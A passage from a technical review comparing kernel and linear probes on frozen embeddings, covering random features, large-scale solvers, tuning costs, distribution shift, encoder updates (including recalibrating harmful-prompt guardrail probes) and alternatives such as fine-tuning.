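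The second term averages to zero over the random offset. The first averages over the normal distribution to the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x - x'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Lu, May and colleagues (2016) explain in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* that Bochner's theorem gives a suitable distribution of $\omega$ for every continuous kernel that depends only on $x - x'$.

The inner product of two feature vectors estimates the kernel value by averaging $D$ random terms, so its typical error is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 features. That error hardly matters for a kernel value of 0.5. But with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, two unit-length embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a kernel value of 0.007, which is smaller than the error. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) tightened Rahimi and Recht's bound on the largest error over a whole region.

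A probe can predict well even if individual kernel values are inaccurate. *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) proves that on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ features give the same worst-case guarantee as exact kernel ridge regression, with an excess error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a million examples, $\sqrt{n}\log n$ is about 14,000. Earlier theory required a number of features proportional to $n$.

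However, exact kernel regression can have a lower error than its worst-case guarantee, and random features may not match it when it does. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) analyses a high-dimensional setting in which random features have a larger error than the exact kernel if there are clearly fewer features than examples. In that setting, matching an exact kernel trained on a million examples would take about a million features.

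Landmarks and random features both turn the kernel probe into a linear probe with more inputs. In speech-recognition experiments, Lu and colleagues used 1,000 classes and more than 100,000 random features, which required about 10⁸ weights. They reported that these models matched well-tuned neural networks of the time.

### Current solvers

Modern solvers start from a guess and improve it by repeatedly multiplying by the kernel matrix. They usually apply a preconditioner, an approximate inverse that reduces the number of passes over the data. Falkon, a widely used solver, needs an $m \times m$ preconditioner for $m$ landmarks, which takes up 40 GB when $m$ is 100,000. *BLOKS* (Vitale, Meanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the landmarks into blocks and inverts a smaller matrix for each, so the memory depends on the block size instead of the total number of landmarks.

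Rathore and colleagues compared solvers on Higgs, a physics dataset of about 10 million examples. Their solver, ASkotch, uses every training point instead of landmarks.

| Solver on Higgs | Landmarks | Training time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falkon | at most 100,000 | 7 minutes | 0.8194 |
| ASkotch | all 8.8 million points | 4 hours | 0.8237 |
| BLOKS | 400,000 | 2 hours | 0.8254 |
| BLOKS | 3.2 million | 14.7 hours | 0.8277 |

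The largest model took more than 100 times as long as Falkon and raised the AUROC by 0.008. On CIFAR10-5M, a dataset of several million images, four solvers scored between 86.9% and 88.0%, with training times from 14 minutes to two hours.

The two groups disagree about landmarks. Rathore and colleagues found that using all points predicts at least as well as using landmarks. But BLOKS beat ASkotch with a fraction of the points, which Vitale and colleagues attribute to ASkotch's less accurate optimisation. Each group tested its own solver against the others. The comparison includes no linear model, so it doesn't show how much the kernel contributes. Higgs has only 28 input features, and computing one kernel value for 1,024-dimensional embeddings takes about 37 times as much work.

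Faster methods exist for special cases. *Fast kernel methods* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) uses fast Fourier transforms to process tens of billions of samples within minutes. But the grids for these transforms grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the approach is infeasible for a general kernel on 1,024 dimensions. The paper's additive models avoid this problem by summing separate functions of the inputs. However, a sum of functions of single coordinates cannot represent a product, so it would fail on XOR.

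### Labels and tuning

In the theory of kernel ridge regression, label noise adds an error roughly proportional to $\mathcal{N}(\lambda)/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $\mathcal{N}(\lambda)$ is the effective dimension at penalty $\lambda$. With 10,000 labels, for example, noise would add about 1% of its variance to the error of a linear probe with an effective dimension of 100, and about 20% to that of a Gaussian-kernel probe with an effective dimension of 2,000. The kernel probe is more accurate only if the extra structure it captures reduces error by more than this difference. A stronger penalty lowers the kernel's effective dimension but also smooths away some of the curvature the kernel was meant to fit.

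The kernel probe may also improve more slowly as labels are added. In the worst case covered by Rudi and colleagues, halving the excess error takes four times as many labels, compared with about twice as many for a model with a fixed, small number of effective weights.

The kernel's width also needs tuning. Trying ten widths with eight penalties takes 80 training runs, compared with eight for a linear probe. At 14 minutes per run, the 80 runs take about 19 hours. The best width can also depend on the solver, as Vitale and colleagues found for EigenPro 4, so a value from one paper may not suit another implementation.

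Clustering has no labels to tune with, so the gains that spectral clustering made from tuning in CLUBench are out of reach in practice.

Spectral clustering needs less memory than kernel probes if the graph links only near neighbours. A million points with 30 neighbours each have 30 million links, which fit in a few hundred megabytes. An exact search for the neighbours takes about 10¹⁵ multiplications, or a few minutes on the same GPU.

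### Changes in the data

A Gaussian kernel probe and a linear probe react differently when new embeddings move away from the training data. Suppose a new scanner shifts every embedding by a vector $\delta$ perpendicular to all differences between the original embeddings. Every kernel value between a new and an old point shrinks by the factor $e^{-\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. For a shift of length $2\sigma$, this factor is 0.14, so the kernel probe's scores move towards its offset. The scores of a linear probe trained with the usual L2 penalty don't change, because its weight vector has no component in the direction of the shift. But a shift along the weight vector changes all the linear probe's scores by the same amount, and the scores alone don't show that the inputs are unfamiliar.

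The experiments below tested small networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers under distribution shift, but not Gaussian kernels. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models to tell whether an answer to a medical question is correct. The training questions were in textbook style, and the test questions were in that style and three others. The table shows the average AUROC of logistic regression and of a network with 128 hidden units.

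| Style of test questions | Logistic regression | Network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.807 | +0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.766 | +0.011 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.743 | +0.039 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.738 | +0.015 |

The network's lead was about the same with and without a change of style. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, it was within the statistical uncertainty. The last three rows include reworded versions of facts from the training set, so both probes' scores there may be too high.

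A simpler probe was sometimes more robust. The difference-of-means probe uses the line between the two class means as its weight vector and has no penalty to tune. It lost 0.075 AUROC on average when the style changed, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression, and scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression on clinical notes. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) also found that probes of this kind matched or beat tuned logistic regression when transferred to a different language model. Without any shift, they scored five points lower than logistic regression in SWORDBENCH, so they may only have an advantage on unfamiliar data.

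Changing the dataset hurt performance more than changing the style, though Mishra and colleagues tested only logistic regression on new datasets. The probe's average AUROC fell by 0.12 on one new set of exam questions and by 0.21 on another. Answer length may explain part of these losses. A language model had rewritten the training questions and tended to make the correct answers longer, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten test sets. Without rewriting, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.653 even on the original dataset.

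Shifts can also change which encoder is best. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained linear probes on 15 frozen encoders to classify white blood cells, then tested them on images from other laboratories and microscopes. On familiar images, every encoder had an F1 score of at least 0.98, averaged over the classes. On images from new sources, scores fell by 34 to 72%. The encoder that ranked first on familiar images dropped to tenth on the most shifted dataset.

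A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is nonlinear, ranked the encoders more consistently than linear probes did. The median correlation between rankings on familiar and new data was 0.65 for nearest neighbours and 0.45 for linear probes. Nearest neighbours were therefore somewhat better for choosing an encoder, but this doesn't show that they classified the new cells more accurately.

### Changes in the model

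Updating the encoder changes the embeddings of the same inputs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* set the thresholds of probes that detect harmful prompts so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm. After one update of the language model Mistral 7B, the linear probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although its AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

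A uniform shift in the scores can produce this pattern. If scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. If scores for harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

The small-network probe failed in nearly as many settings as the linear probe and showed the same pattern. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.0079. In all nine settings, the factors by which the two probes' false-alarm rates changed were within 1.5 times of each other.

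To reset the threshold, the operator can run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and find the score that 1% of them exceed. This brings the false-alarm rate back near its target, but it didn't always restore detection. After the Mistral update, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from about 40% before.

Correcting for changed inputs without labels is harder when class proportions change too. Sharma and Tapadiva found that standardising each embedding coordinate on the new images helped when the classes were about equally common, but reduced the F1 score by 0.07 to 0.08 when one cell type dominated, as in real blood samples. Giving each predicted class equal weight when computing the averages raised the score by 0.059 on average, and the score averaged over encoders improved in all 18 test scenarios.

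### Alternatives to a kernel

When a linear probe falls short, changing the embedding is often a better investment than adding a kernel. There are four main options.

Switching to a stronger encoder requires one new pass over the data, and the probe can stay linear. On the blood-cell dataset with the largest distribution shift, linear probes scored from 0.386 to 0.704 depending on the encoder, although all the encoders had scored nearly the same on familiar images. Testing several encoders on a small labelled sample from the place of use is therefore more informative than comparing their published scores.

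**An intermediate layer can be a better choice than the last.** *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) probed vision transformers at every layer and found that the last layers do worse when the data differ from the pretraining data, while intermediate layers hold up better. Under a large shift, the best features came from inside a transformer block, just after the activation function of its feedforward network. Storing one vector per layer for a million images takes about 100 GB for a model with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions, so it makes sense to choose the layer on a subset of the images.

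Concatenating 1,024-dimensional embeddings from two encoders doubles the linear probe to about two million weights, compared with ten million for a probe on 10,000 random features. The best linear probe on the joined vector is at least as good as the best on either part, because it can give the other part zero weight. With few labels, the additional weights can still make the trained probe less accurate. In clustering experiments by Peng and colleagues, joining a text embedding to CLIP's image embedding helped far more than any standard kernel did. A linear probe on the joined vector can add evidence from the two encoders but not multiply it, so a task that depends on their interaction still needs a product term.

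Fine-tuning the encoder can recover information that the frozen embedding lacks, which a kernel cannot do. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* compared several adaptation methods, and linear probing used the least compute but had the lowest AUROC, at 59.5%. A training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so ten epochs of fine-tuning take about 30 times as much as computing the embeddings once. Any stored embeddings also have to be recomputed afterwards.

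Fine-tuning can make a model less robust. On ten datasets with a distribution shift, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning averaged 2 points higher accuracy than linear probing on familiar data but 7 points lower on shifted data. They traced the problem to the new classifier layer, which starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors change the encoder's features for the training examples, and features for other kinds of input no longer match. Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from it reduced the problem, with accuracy 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points higher on shifted data.
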